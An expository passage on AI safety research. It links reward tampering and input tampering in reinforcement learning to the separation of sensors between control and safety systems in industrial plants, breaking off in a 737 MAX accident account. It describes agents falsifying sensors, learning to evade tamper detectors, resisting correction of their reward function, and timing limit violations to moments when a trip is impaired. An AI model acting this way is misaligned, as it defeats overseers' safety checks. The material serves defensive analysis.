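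An agent may stand to gain from changing a variable that it cannot influence. The controller could pump more if the trip's limit were 9.5 metres instead of 9, so the limit has what decision theorists call value of control. If the limit is set in a locked cabinet and no causal path leads to it from the controller's decision, the controller has no instrumental control incentive over it. The designer can also remove the path from a variable to the agent's reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues consider a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. It may gain by changing its users' opinions, for instance because emotional users click more predictably. If it is instead rewarded for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the users' original opinions, it no longer gains by changing those opinions, but it still has a reason to choose posts that people like.

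### Tampering with a rule and tampering with its inputs

In reinforcement learning, the reward usually comes from a program, the reward function, that turns information about the world into a number. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can interfere with this process. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the program or the feedback used to train the program. In input tampering, the agent changes the information the program receives but leaves the program intact.

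They illustrate both with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area, so at each step the agent should earn one point for every diamond there and lose one for every rock. In one version, two tiles on the grid hold the points for a diamond and for a rock, and each value switches between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on its tile. The values start out wrong, rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds, and a visit to the user's tile corrects them. An ordinary reward-maximising agent gets the most reward by setting both values to +1 and pushing all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

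In the other version, the program counts the diamonds it observes in the goal area, but it can observe only four tiles near the agent. A special tile adds a fake diamond to the program's view of one of these four, like a picture taped to a camera lens, so the fake moves with the agent. The highest-reward plan is to put up four fakes and walk to the goal area. The program correctly counts the diamonds it observes, even if the agent never moves the real one.

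Input tampering is hard to define because ordinary actions, such as turning its head, also change the view from an agent's camera. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering when it takes the relationship between the observation and the facts that matter for the task outside its intended range. By this test, warming a thermometer is tampering, and so is holding a photograph in front of a camera, even though the camera correctly shows what is in front of it. Exploiting a badly chosen reward does not count as tampering. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race, but this was not tampering because the game's score really did go up.

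Raising the tank trip's limit from 9 metres to 11 changes the rule, while jamming the float or entering the wrong tank height changes the input. Comparing the trip's program with an approved copy would reveal the altered limit but not the jammed float.

### The delusion box and corrupt rewards

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) considered an extreme case of input tampering. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and an agent. The agent writes a function, and the box applies it to each observation before passing it on. At first the function changes nothing. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents, all with unlimited computing power, would use the box.

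The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to set its reward to the maximum, 1, and leaves its other observations unchanged. If it would otherwise expect an average reward of *r*, it starts doing so no later than when its estimated probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), which is two-thirds for *r* = 0.5. An agent that seeks a goal defined by its observations also uses the box. So does an agent that seeks to predict its observations, because it can feed itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge does not use the box constantly, because it learns little from a box it has programmed itself.

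An agent that only receives rewards may be unable to tell which ones are false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models this problem as a corrupt reward decision process. Every state *s* has a true reward *R*(*s*) and a corruption function *C*ₛ, and the agent observes only *C*ₛ(*R*(*s*)). In one of the paper's examples, a household robot observes the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the shower short-circuits its sensor.

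"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" defines regret as how much less true reward an agent gets than the best possible policy would. Its no-free-lunch theorem states that if any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 both in the shower and when it bakes cakes. In one world, the shower is truly worth 0 and baking 1. In the mirror world, the shower is worth 1 and baking 0, but the corruption also differs, so the robot observes the same rewards. A robot that spends a share *p* of its time in the shower and the rest baking earns an average true reward of 1 − *p* per step in the first world and *p* in the mirror world. At least one of these is no more than a half, and the robot cannot learn from experience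 which world it is in.

Restricting corruption to a few states does not necessarily help. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues construct a case in which only two states are corrupt, good states are plentiful and the agent can move freely, but an agent that tries to infer the true rewards still settles in a bad state. With ten risky states, it loses 0.9 of a possible 1 per step. They also consider assuming that observed rewards are always within ε of the true ones, much as Dean and colleagues do for measurements of a system's state. They reject this because in all their examples a worthless state can produce the maximum reading.

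Learning becomes possible when the agent can get information about a state's reward without being in that state. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen about the shower. If at most *q* states corrupt the information available in them, the agent can learn each state's reward by hearing about it either from one state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states, since in the second case true reports outnumber false ones. Fawzi and colleagues' condition for recovering from falsified sensors has the same form, with sensors in place of states.

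### Why a block gives the agent a reason to tamper

These papers deal mainly with rewards. Extending their analysis to a constraint layer's sensor is an inference from their definitions, and none of them proves that the extension holds for a plant like the tank.

Blocking an action changes what happens next, and therefore the agent's return, the total reward it collects over time. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how this affects a learner when a layer replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. The proposed action takes effect if it passes the check; otherwise the replacement does, and the reward changes accordingly. A controller that proposes to pump near the limit therefore learns that the proposal brings no reward. Since the trip's reading determines whether the check passes, the reading lies on a causal path to the controller's utility, even though nobody rewards the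 controller for a low reading.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, come closest to this case. They study learners whose actions a supervisor or filter may change before they take effect. Such a learner might choose actions that do not trigger a change, or it might alter its environment so that the supervisor or filter intervenes less, for example by hiding from its overseer or disabling an off switch in advance. Falsifying a sensor in advance has the same purpose as disabling the switch.

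The learning algorithm affects whether training favours such behaviour. Methods that try out whole policies and keep those that collect the most reward can favour any way of avoiding a block. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state, and it looks ahead by assuming that the best action in the next state will be available, even if the layer would block it. Langlois and Everitt prove that it learns the policy that would be best if the layer did not exist. Sarsa, a related algorithm, can behave either way, depending on whether it looks ahead with the action the policy chose or the one the layer let through.

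A Q-learning controller would expect to keep pumping whatever the trip's sensor reported, so it would gain nothing by falsifying the reading. However, the usual proofs that Q-learning converges don't cover this case, because they assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and a trip that always works never lets the pump run on a full tank. Langlois and Everitt also point out that a learner that ignores interference will not notice that it has damaged itself, because damage, like the trip, changes what its actions do.

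The controller's incentive to falsify a sensor also depends on whether it shares that sensor with the trip. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note that if a variable affects an agent's utility only through the agent's own later actions, the agent can gain only by making the variable more informative. A controller with a private gauge therefore gains from keeping it accurate. If the trip uses that gauge too, the controller may gain from falsifying it but would lose information it needs. Giving the trip a separate sensor protects against shared faults, but a controller that can reach both sensors can then falsify the trip's reading while keeping its own accurate.

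### How much detection and punishment are needed

Suppose the controller earns 10 for an hour in which it evades the limit and 6 for an hour in which it complies. Falsifying the reading reduces its payoff by 1. With probability *q*, someone detects the falsification, and the controller incurs a penalty *P* but keeps what it earned. The expected payoff is 10 − 1 − *qP* from tampering and 6 from compliance, so the controller gains by tampering when *qP* is below 3.

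If inspectors catch one falsification in ten, the penalty has to exceed 30, or five honest hours' earnings. If they catch one in a hundred, it has to exceed 300. Detection works much better when it comes early enough to restore the limit, because a controller that is caught then earns 6 instead of 10. The controller then gains by tampering only when *q*(*P* + 4) is below 3, so no penalty is needed if the plant catches at least three falsifications in four this early. With a better lock that raises the cost of tampering from 1 to 5, the controller loses by tampering even when nobody checks.

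False alarms weaken a penalty because honest controllers incur it too. If an honest controller triggers the alarm with probability *f*, a controller gains by tampering when (*q* − *f*)*P* is below 3. Liu and colleagues' false data leave the residual unchanged, so a residual test is no more likely to flag a controller that uses them than an honest one. Then *q* equals *f*, and no penalty is large enough to deter tampering.

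An agent may also learn to lower *q*. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to detect tampering in a simulated world where the reward depended on the distance between two blocks the agent could move. They penalised the agent when the detector indicated possible tampering, and ended the episode when the estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%. The detector worked well on an agent trained without it, but an agent trained against it eventually learned to move the blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes.

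A penalty also has to influence whatever produces the behaviour. A fine can deter a human operator who expects it, but a policy that no longer learns will respond only to penalties it can anticipate. If it cannot anticipate them, engineers have to apply them during training, when they may not yet know all the ways to falsify the reading.

### Removing the gain

Penalties leave the causal path in place and make it less profitable. Researchers on reward tampering have mostly looked for ways to remove it.

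Current-reward-function optimisation, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, removes the link from the future reward function to the agent's score. The agent predicts the results of a plan and scores them with its current reward function, so rewriting the function does not raise the score. But such an agent may resist correction. If it accounts for how a new reward function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to preserve the old one, and on the grid it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A version that plans as though its current function would govern all its later actions does not avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds. Even for this version, the guarantee assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption fails if, for example, other people can read the function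 and use it to decide whether to cooperate. The method also does not address false inputs, since the current function would reward a fake diamond too.

Bill Hibbard proposed scoring the agent's model of the world instead of its observations, which removes the direct link from observation to reward. An agent that has taped a fake diamond to its lens can still work out where the real one is, and a reward function computed from the agent's model will not count the fake. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that the model has to be accurate, but argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. For example, it may shoot itself with a pistol that it models as a hair dryer. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues add that the reward function must be able to interpret the model, which is hard when the model consists of a neural network's internal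 numbers. Honest observations also have to reveal the true state at least some of the time, or nothing would lead the model to represent it.

Uesato and colleagues propose decoupled approval, which removes the link from an action to the feedback on that action. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training adjusts the policy using only that rating. Suppose the supervisor rates pumping at 1 and tampering at 0, and carrying out the tampering adds 5 to the rating returned. In ordinary training, tampering gets 5 and pumping gets 1. If the agent draws each action half the time, the decoupled ratings average 3.5 for pumping and 2.5 for tampering. The corruption raises both averages by 2.5, so pumping still leads by 1.

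The general proof has the same structure. If *k* is the rated action, δ(*k*) its true rating, *c* the corruption and π the policy, the average update is

E[(δ(*k*) + *c*) ∇log π(*k*)] = E[δ(*k*) ∇log π(*k*)] + E[*c*] E[∇log π(*k*)].

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to one. The expectations of *c* and ∇log π(*k*) separate only because the agent draws its two actions independently and the corruption does not depend on which action the supervisor is rating. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for actions they call self-aggrandising, which raise their own ratings in particular. The supervisor must also be able to judge the long-term consequences of actions that nobody takes. In their simulated world, which may not satisfy the assumption, the better of two decoupled agents tampered in 6% of episodes,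 compared with 78% for an agent with ordinary training.

All three methods protect the reward, but the controller gains from giving the trip a false reading because fuel really does flow through the open valve. A correct reward function, an accurate model and an honest supervisor who cares only about output would all count that fuel. An accurate model could make the problem worse, since the agent could use it to predict that a false reading will keep the valve open.

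The methods help if the reward they protect includes the limit. In the worked example, the agent would gain nothing by tampering if more than 3 were subtracted from its reward for any hour in which the modelled level exceeds 9 metres. But enforcement would then depend on the agent's own model, and the company installed the trip because it did not want to rely on the agent to enforce the limit.

The company can also act on the path through the valve. It can put the sensor out of the controller's reach, which removes the arrow from the decision to the reading, or it can credit the controller with the fuel it would have pumped if the trip had not acted. With that credit, the controller gains nothing from a false reading, but it also has no reason to avoid proposing dangerous actions, so the tank's safety depends entirely on the trip.

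### Whether trained agents pursue their reward

The argument so far assumes an agent that chooses whatever brings the most reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner objects that training need not produce such an agent. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. In his view, during training reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and the trained network will not come to value reward primarily for its own sake. A controller that has never falsified a reading has received no reinforcement for doing so, however much reward falsifying one would bring.

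In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the world. The essay therefore does not cover an agent that searches through predicted futures for the highest reward. Such an agent could find a way to raise its reward by falsifying a measurement, even if it had never tried doing so.

Uesato and colleagues also warn against inferring an agent's aim from its reward. When they left one statistical correction out of their decoupled version of Q-learning, the algorithm could converge to tampering even though the feedback function was the same. They therefore define an algorithm's incentives by the policy that training converges to and the direction in which each update moves the policy. Under this definition, a training algorithm can have an incentive to tamper even if the agent has no desires.

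A reply to Turner on constraint layers rests on the same point. Suppose engineers train a hundred controllers from different random starting points and keep the one that pumps the most. If one happens to pump in the bursts that make a sticky float lag, it may earn a reward of 9 an hour while the others earn 6, and the engineers will choose it whether or not it represents the reward internally. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment by Saunders and others in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions.

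Turner's objection is stronger when the tampering is elaborate. A controller may discover a sticky float by chance, but it is unlikely to forge a maintenance record that way if the forgery takes twenty steps and only the last one is rewarded. A language model depends less on chance because it has been pretrained on text about sensors, limits and audits. It may attempt a deliberate falsification the first time a trip interferes with its task, and reinforcement learning can reinforce the attempt if it works.

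## How industrial safety systems keep their sensors apart from control

Refineries and chemical plants usually keep the controller away from the trip's sensor by building two systems. The basic process control system runs the plant from minute to minute, reading instruments and adjusting valves and pumps. The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches. It acts only when a measurement crosses a limit, bringing the process to a safe state, usually by shutting it down. On the fuel tank, the gauge and filling valve belong to the control system, and the high-level trip is a small safety instrumented system.

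Engineers rate a safety system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. A trip that fails on one demand in a hundred has a risk reduction factor of 100, because only one in a hundred of the events it guards against becomes an accident. This calculation holds only if the event that creates the demand does not also disable the trip. If the control system and the trip share a sensor, a fault in that sensor can both create the demand and disable the trip.

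### What IEC 61511 requires

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, IEC 61511. The current edition was published in 2016 and amended in 2017, and IEC (2026) still includes it in the latest set of the series. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) contains the text of the first edition, from 2003, which India adopted without changes.

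Under the 2003 edition, a company can leave its control system outside the standard only if that system is separate enough not to compromise the safety system. The two may still exchange operating information. For a system that performs both safety and other functions, a note defines adequate independence as meaning that neither a failure of the other functions nor programming access to their software can cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. Because it includes programming access, this definition also covers an agent that can rewrite the control software when nothing has failed.

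The 2003 edition allows safety and control systems to share sensors. But if a safety device's failure would upset the process and create a demand on the safety function, a plant may use that device for control only after an analysis has confirmed that the overall risk is acceptable. When a shared sensor fails, the demand arises immediately, and the safety system may be unable to respond.

The control system can also provide some protection, but the standard limits how much credit a company can take for it. The 2003 edition required the risk reduction factor to be below 10. The current edition allows up to 10, as Ed Marszal, a longtime member of the American committee on the standard, explains in a 2025 podcast from Kenexis, the safety consultancy he heads. To claim more, a company would have to design its control system to the requirements for safety systems.

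Marszal's example is a fired heater, in which liquid flows through tubes inside a furnace. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The control system can turn the burner down to a minimum flame, which avoids the long restart that follows a full shutdown. It can also sound an alarm when the tubes get too hot, so that an operator can intervene. If each protection is credited with reducing the risk by a factor of 10, the two together are credited with a factor of 100.

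The current edition lets the control system have at most two roles in any one accident sequence. If a pump with its own switch in the field breaks down, the company can count both protections. If the control system's flow loop caused the low flow, that failure counts as one role, so the company can count only one protection. Marszal adds that it probably cannot choose the burner turndown, which would normally use the same flow sensor as the failed loop.

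Marszal defends the limit of two with fault-tree analysis, which traces how combinations of component failures lead to an accident. Two protections that share only a processor can reach a combined factor of 100, but three cannot reach 1,000, because the processor's own failures become too important. A backup processor does not solve this, because it takes over only when the system detects that the main processor has failed. An undetected failure therefore disables every protection that depends on the pair.

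### What a shared sensor costs

Mike Boudreaux of Emerson, which sells control and safety systems, recounts another case that Marszal supplied, in which a refinery heater had a single flow transmitter for both control and the low-flow trip. Insulation fell off the small pipes that connected the transmitter to the process, and the liquid in them froze, leaving the reading stuck. When an operator lowered the target flow, the controller began to close the valve. The reading did not fall, so the controller kept going until it had cut off the flow. The trip did not act because it used the same reading. The tubes overheated, and the heater exploded.

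A simple calculation shows how much difference a second transmitter can make. The 2003 edition tells designers not to assume that an ordinary control system has fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, which is 0.088 a year. Suppose a control system fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, the transmitter causes 40% of these failures, and the trip fails on one demand in a hundred. With separate sensors, the expected number of accidents is

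0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year,

or one in a thousand years. With a shared transmitter, the trip cannot respond to the 40% of failures that begin there, and the total is

0.04 × 1 + 0.06 × 0.01 = 0.0406 a year,

or about one in 25 years. The trip now fails on 41% of demands, so its risk reduction factor is about 2.5 instead of 100. Better logic or a better shut-off valve would hardly help. If the rest of the trip failed only once in a thousand demands, the shared design would still have 0.040 accidents a year.

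The calculation assumes that every dangerous failure of the transmitter also disables the trip. This is reasonable for the tank, where a falsely low reading keeps the controller pumping and prevents the trip from acting. The 40% share is illustrative, and a real plant would need its own figure.

### The nuclear rule and the feedwater problem

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies a similar principle to reactors in General Design Criterion 24, which NRC's *Acceptance Criteria and Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control Systems Important to Safety* (2007) quotes in full. If any single control component fails, or any single protection component that both systems use fails or is removed from service, what remains must still satisfy "all reliability, redundancy, and independence requirements" of the protection system. Designers may therefore share a sensor between the two systems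 if the protection system would still meet those requirements without it. An optional licensing route for newer designs replaces the General Design Criteria with general safety objectives, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*.

IEEE 279, a 1971 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, has a more specific requirement. If one random failure can both cause a control action that makes protection necessary and disable one of the channels that should provide the protection, the remaining channels must still work after a second random failure. The standard counts sensors as part of the protection system, so using separate computers for control and protection would not be enough to satisfy it. According to NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers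 Standard 603-2018* (2025), reactors with construction permits from 1971 to 1999 must meet either IEEE 279 or its successor, IEEE 603.

Westinghouse reactors show why the second failure matters. Each has several steam generators, which use heat from the reactor to boil water and drive the turbine. If the feedwater supply stops, the water boils away and the reactor loses a means of cooling. Three sensors measure the water level in each steam generator, and the reactor shuts down if two of the three read very low. Originally, the feedwater controller also used one of the three.

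Suppose this sensor, A, fails and reads high. The controller closes the feedwater valve, and the true level falls. Sensor A still reads high, so it cannot vote for a shutdown. Sensors B and C can still provide the two votes needed, but if B has also failed, the low-level trip does not act. The failure of A has therefore both cut off the water and removed the protection's only spare channel.

*Instrumentation and Control* (2007), a chapter of the safety report for the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia, examines this pair of failures and describes how operators or measurements other than the failed pair would protect the reactor. Below about 20% power, operators normally control the feedwater by hand and have time to respond. From there to about 54%, the plant can rely on measurements such as reactor temperature and the levels in the unaffected steam generators. At higher power, the reactor shuts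 down if steam flow exceeds feedwater flow and one level sensor reads low.

Another solution is to add a fourth channel. Surry has four sensors for the reactor's neutron flux, which indicates its power, and two high readings are enough to shut the reactor down. If the sensor that the controller uses fails and reads too low, the controller may withdraw control rods and raise the power. Even if a second sensor has also failed, the remaining two can still trigger a shutdown.

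The median signal selector prevents a single bad reading from causing the demand. *Advanced Digital Feedwater Control System Median Signal Selector* (Erin and Adams, 1988) describes Westinghouse's version for the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota. The selector receives all three level readings and passes the middle one to the feedwater controller. If the sensors read 30%, 40% and 50%, the controller receives 40%. If the sensor at 50% then jumps to 100%, the controller still receives 40% and leaves the valve where it is. If the sensor at 40% jumps instead, the controller receives 50%, which comes from a working sensor.

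One failed sensor can still disable a protection channel, but it no longer cuts off the feedwater, so the IEEE 279 condition about a second failure does not apply. Westinghouse therefore proposed removing a separate trip on low feedwater flow. Surry uses median selectors for its temperature signals.

A median selector protects the plant from one bad sensor, but not when two fail high. Erin and Adams also acknowledge that this protection depends on the selector continuing to choose the median, and they describe self-tests for it. Because the selector is part of the control system's equipment, a controller that could rewrite its own configuration could bypass it.

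### Redundant sensors that fail together

Installing two sensors for the same trip seems to make it much more reliable. Suppose each sensor has an average of 0.02 dangerous, undetected failures a year, and technicians test and repair both once a year. The trip acts if either sensor reads above the limit. The chance that a given sensor has failed *t* years after a test is about 0.02*t*. This averages 0.01 over the year, so a single sensor would miss about one demand in a hundred.

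If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both sensors have failed by time *t* is (0.02*t*)². The average of *t*² over a year is one third, so the average chance is 0.00013. This is slightly higher than 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, because both sensors are most likely to have failed late in the year, just before the test.

Now suppose that 10% of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables both. Reliability engineers call this share β. Joint failures occur 0.002 times a year and last half a year on average before the test finds them. The probability of failure on demand becomes

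(0.9 × 0.02)² / 3 + 0.1 × 0.02 / 2 = 0.00011 + 0.00100 ≈ 0.0011.

Common causes account for about 90% of the total. The second sensor improves the trip by a factor of 9, compared with 75 if all failures were unrelated. A third sensor with the same weaknesses would only reduce the result from 0.0011 to 0.0010, while testing every six months would halve it.

The result depends heavily on β, which is hard to estimate. In *Diversity and Independence with Regard to BPCS and SIS Systems*, Creef cites a study in which the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF reviewed maintenance records for sensors and valves at six facilities and found higher shares of common-cause failures than those in a standard handbook. If β were 20% in the example, the trip would fail on 0.0021 of demands, nearly double the earlier figure.

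SINTEF uses the term "coupling factor" for a feature that exposes several components to the same cause of failure, such as a common design, the same surroundings, or the same people doing the installation or maintenance. Some coupling factors are easy to miss on a drawing. Marszal notes that two flow transmitters may have separate connections to a pipe, but the same dirty liquid can plug both.

Programs written by different people can still fail on the same inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified missile-defence decision. After an acceptance test, every program ran on the same million random inputs. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. But there were 1,255 inputs on which at least two programs failed, far more than independent failures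 would produce. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

The students had not copied one another. Some parts of the problem were harder, and different students made mistakes there. For example, several programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which loses precision when the angles are small. The experiment refutes the assumption that programs written separately fail independently. It does not provide a value of β for industrial software, because it tested student programs on a single problem. A vote among several programs may still be more reliable than any one of them. Engineers at a plant with two makes of level transmitter should therefore look for difficulties that both manufacturers faced, as well as for shared parts.

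### Removing shared causes

Designers can reduce β by measuring the same condition in different ways. General Design Criterion 22 calls for diversity in design and principles of operation where practical. On the tank, sticky residue can jam a float but does not affect a radar gauge, which times an echo from the liquid's surface. Foam can disturb the echo but has little effect on a pressure sensor at the bottom, which infers the level from the liquid's weight. That sensor reads low if the company switches to a lighter fuel. A plant with two of these instruments is unlikely to lose both to one physical cause, although a wrong tank height in the settings could still cause both to fail.

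A backup safety system can use different logic from the main system and still depend on the same sensors. The Surry nuclear plant has a backup that shuts down the turbine and reactor if the main protection system fails to do so. Its logic circuits differ from the main system's as far as practical, and its cables take different routes. But it reads steam-generator levels from the existing instruments, so it protects against a fault in the main system's logic much better than against a fault in the level sensors.

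Fail-safe wiring puts equipment into a safe state when a signal or power is lost. In a common arrangement, an electric current holds a shut-off valve open against a spring. If the wire breaks or the power fails, the spring closes the valve. General Design Criterion 23 requires protection systems to go to a safe or otherwise acceptable state after disconnection, loss of power or exposure to conditions such as fire. For equipment that does not go to a safe state by itself, the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 requires circuit monitoring, an assured power supply and detection of any power loss.

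An agent that cuts the wire to such a trip stops the plant. To keep the plant running past the limit, it has to supply a believable signal. Coded interlock switches on machine guards also make this kind of deception harder. Fail-safe wiring does not protect against a believable false reading, such as the frozen flow measurement at the refinery. It also turns every loose connection into a shutdown, which gives operators a reason to install bypasses. The current edition of IEC 61511 lists bypasses among the possible common causes, and Marszal gives the example of one switch that disables several protections.

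A one-way data link lets the control system read the safety system's measurements but not send anything back. One design uses an optical fibre with a light source at the safety end and only a light detector at the control end, so no software setting can reverse it. NRC's *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), a draft guide, mentions hardware-based one-way devices as an acceptable way to prevent unauthorised electronic access to safety systems. The device protects only its own path. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry group, notes that some plants use one engineering workstation to program both systems, usually with access protection for the safety part. Someone who gets past that protection can change the safety system's trip settings without using the data link.

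A pressure relief valve limits the pressure in a vessel without converting it into a reading that could be falsified. A spring holds a disc shut, and the disc lifts when the force from the pressure exceeds the spring's. For example, if the spring pushes with 1,000 newtons on a disc of 10 square centimetres, the valve opens at 10 bar above the surrounding pressure. An agent that controls every computer in the plant can delay the valve's opening only by keeping the pressure down.

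The valve can still fail if deposits plug it, a technician fits the wrong spring, or a closed valve in the pipe below it cuts it off from the vessel. Both editions of IEC 61511 call for designers to consider whether whatever plugs a relief valve could also plug the safety system's sensors. Mechanical devices also can't enforce every limit. An overflow pipe can respond directly to the height of a liquid, but limiting the concentration of a toxic gas in a room requires an instrument to detect the gas.

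### The case for sharing sensors

Separate instruments cost money and create work. Boudreaux notes that sharing them means fewer devices, less wiring, simpler piping and sometimes fewer leaks. Erin and Adams explain that Westinghouse's control systems take many of their signals from the protection sensors, through isolation devices, because both systems need nearly the same measurements. Sharing sensors prevents instrument drift from giving the two systems different level readings. This helps preserve the margin between normal operation and the trip limit, avoids unnecessary shutdowns and reduces calibration work.

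The 61508 Association describes a range of designs for control and safety systems. In the most separate designs, the two systems have their own computers, networks and programming tools, often from different suppliers, with no connection between them. In the most integrated, they run in the same logic unit, sometimes on different processors. Designs that share a network but keep separate logic units are increasingly common, while fully combined systems were still rare in 2017. A combined system can offer more extensive automatic fault detection.

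The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, argues in *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023) that separate, diverse systems add complexity, take resources away from work that matters more for safety, and still leave some common causes of failure unaddressed. It wants plants to use diversity where an engineering analysis supports it. The Knight and Leveson result gives this argument some support, since a plant could pay for two programs and still get the same failures in both.

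A shared design can handle random faults quite well if it has enough sensors. Suppose three transmitters serve both systems. The controller uses their median, and the trip acts when any two exceed the limit. Each transmitter fails dangerously 0.04 times a year, as in the earlier example, and one failure in ten disables all three. If only one fails, the controller ignores its reading, and technicians notice the disagreement and repair it. Joint failures cause 0.004 accidents a year, and the control system's other faults add 0.06 × 0.01. The total is about 0.005 accidents a year, compared with 0.041 for one shared transmitter.

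A separate trip sensor of the same make may be no better than this. If one in ten of the control transmitter's failures also disables the trip sensor, joint failures again cause 0.004 accidents a year. The remaining control failures add 0.096 × 0.01, or about 0.001, which brings the total to about 0.005. To get back to 0.001, the company needs a trip sensor that does not share the control sensor's weaknesses.

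The main objection to a shared design is that it is much harder to analyse. Boudreaux accepts that the usual method of adding up protection layers often cannot handle it, and that a more rigorous analysis can cost more than the plant saves on equipment. Len Laskowski, whose advice Boudreaux quotes, suggests having at least three transmitters before considering a shared design, and finds separate layers much easier to defend. Creef adds that a safety system's certificate covers only that system, not what it shares with the control system in a particular plant, such as a configuration tool, a database or a design team. Creef works for HIMA, which makes safety systems, and Boudreaux's employer sells integrated ones, but both want the plant's owner to look for common causes of failure in any shared design.

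Sharing also affects who can change the trip's inputs. The 61508 Association finds that cybersecurity risks grow with integration, and that independence is harder to demonstrate when the control and safety systems run on one controller. The accident rates in these calculations do not include cybersecurity risks.

### Random faults and agents that seek the gap

Reliability calculations assume that faults occur at random and that nothing drives the process toward them. An agent optimizing the process can violate both assumptions without breaking into any system.

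The frequency of demands may change first. In the earlier example, the control system places a demand on the trip about once in ten years. A learned controller rewarded for filling the tank as high as possible might reach the trip's limit every week. If the trip has one sensor that fails 0.02 times a year, the controller will reach the limit within a week of almost any failure, long before the annual test finds it. The accident rate then approaches 0.02 a year, 20 times the original 0.001, although the sensor is no less reliable than before.

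An agent could also time its violations for when the trip is impaired. A one-way link stops the control system from altering the trip's measurements but still lets it read them. A controller that has learned to recognize a stuck sensor or an active bypass could push past the limit only at those times. The probability of failure on demand is an average over the year, so it is a poor guide to how likely the trip is to fail when demands are timed this way.

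The common-cause share, β, also loses its meaning when the agent can alter the sensors, because it describes only how often corrosion, dirt or a careless repair has affected two instruments together. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem on falsified sensors is a better guide in that case.

The third edition of IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, has no binding requirements of its own on malicious action outside the hazard and risk analysis, and IEC refers readers to separate security standards. The current edition of IEC 61511 includes requirements on security risk, which IEC's *Functional safety* (2020) lists among the changes from the first edition. Deliberate interference with safety systems is a practical concern, since the Triton malware reached a petrochemical plant's safety controllers in 2017.

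A designer can adapt the arithmetic by treating every sensor that the agent can alter as already failed. In the two-sensor example, if the agent can alter one sensor, the trip's probability of failure on demand rises from 0.0011 to 0.01, the figure for the other sensor alone. If the agent can alter both, the designer can't count on the trip for any protection, however often technicians test it.

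## Accidents in which faulty readings misled protective systems

Accident investigations often find causes of failure that the designers' reliability calculations left out. Official investigations of four accidents, and one manufacturer's report of a design flaw, show how wrong or misleading readings can reach a protective system or its operators without anyone intending to deceive.

### One sensor at a time on the Boeing 737 MAX

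The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up further when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is already high. A wing stalls if this angle grows too large, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by turning the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle exceeded a threshold.

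The Boeing 737 MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side. Its two flight control computers take turns, and MCAS used only the sensor on the side of the computer in charge, according to Code7700, a website for pilots. The pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with the trim switches on their control wheels. But if the measured angle was still too high, MCAS lowered the nose again five seconds later, according to *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, Sumwalt's (2019) testimony to the US Senate as chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board.

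In Denpasar on 28 October 2018, maintenance staff replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor of a 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air. The new sensor read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the captain cut the power to the stabilizer's motor. The crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, they reported airspeed and altitude warnings, but not that they had cut the power or that a stall warning had run throughout the flight. The alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors was not available on this aircraft.

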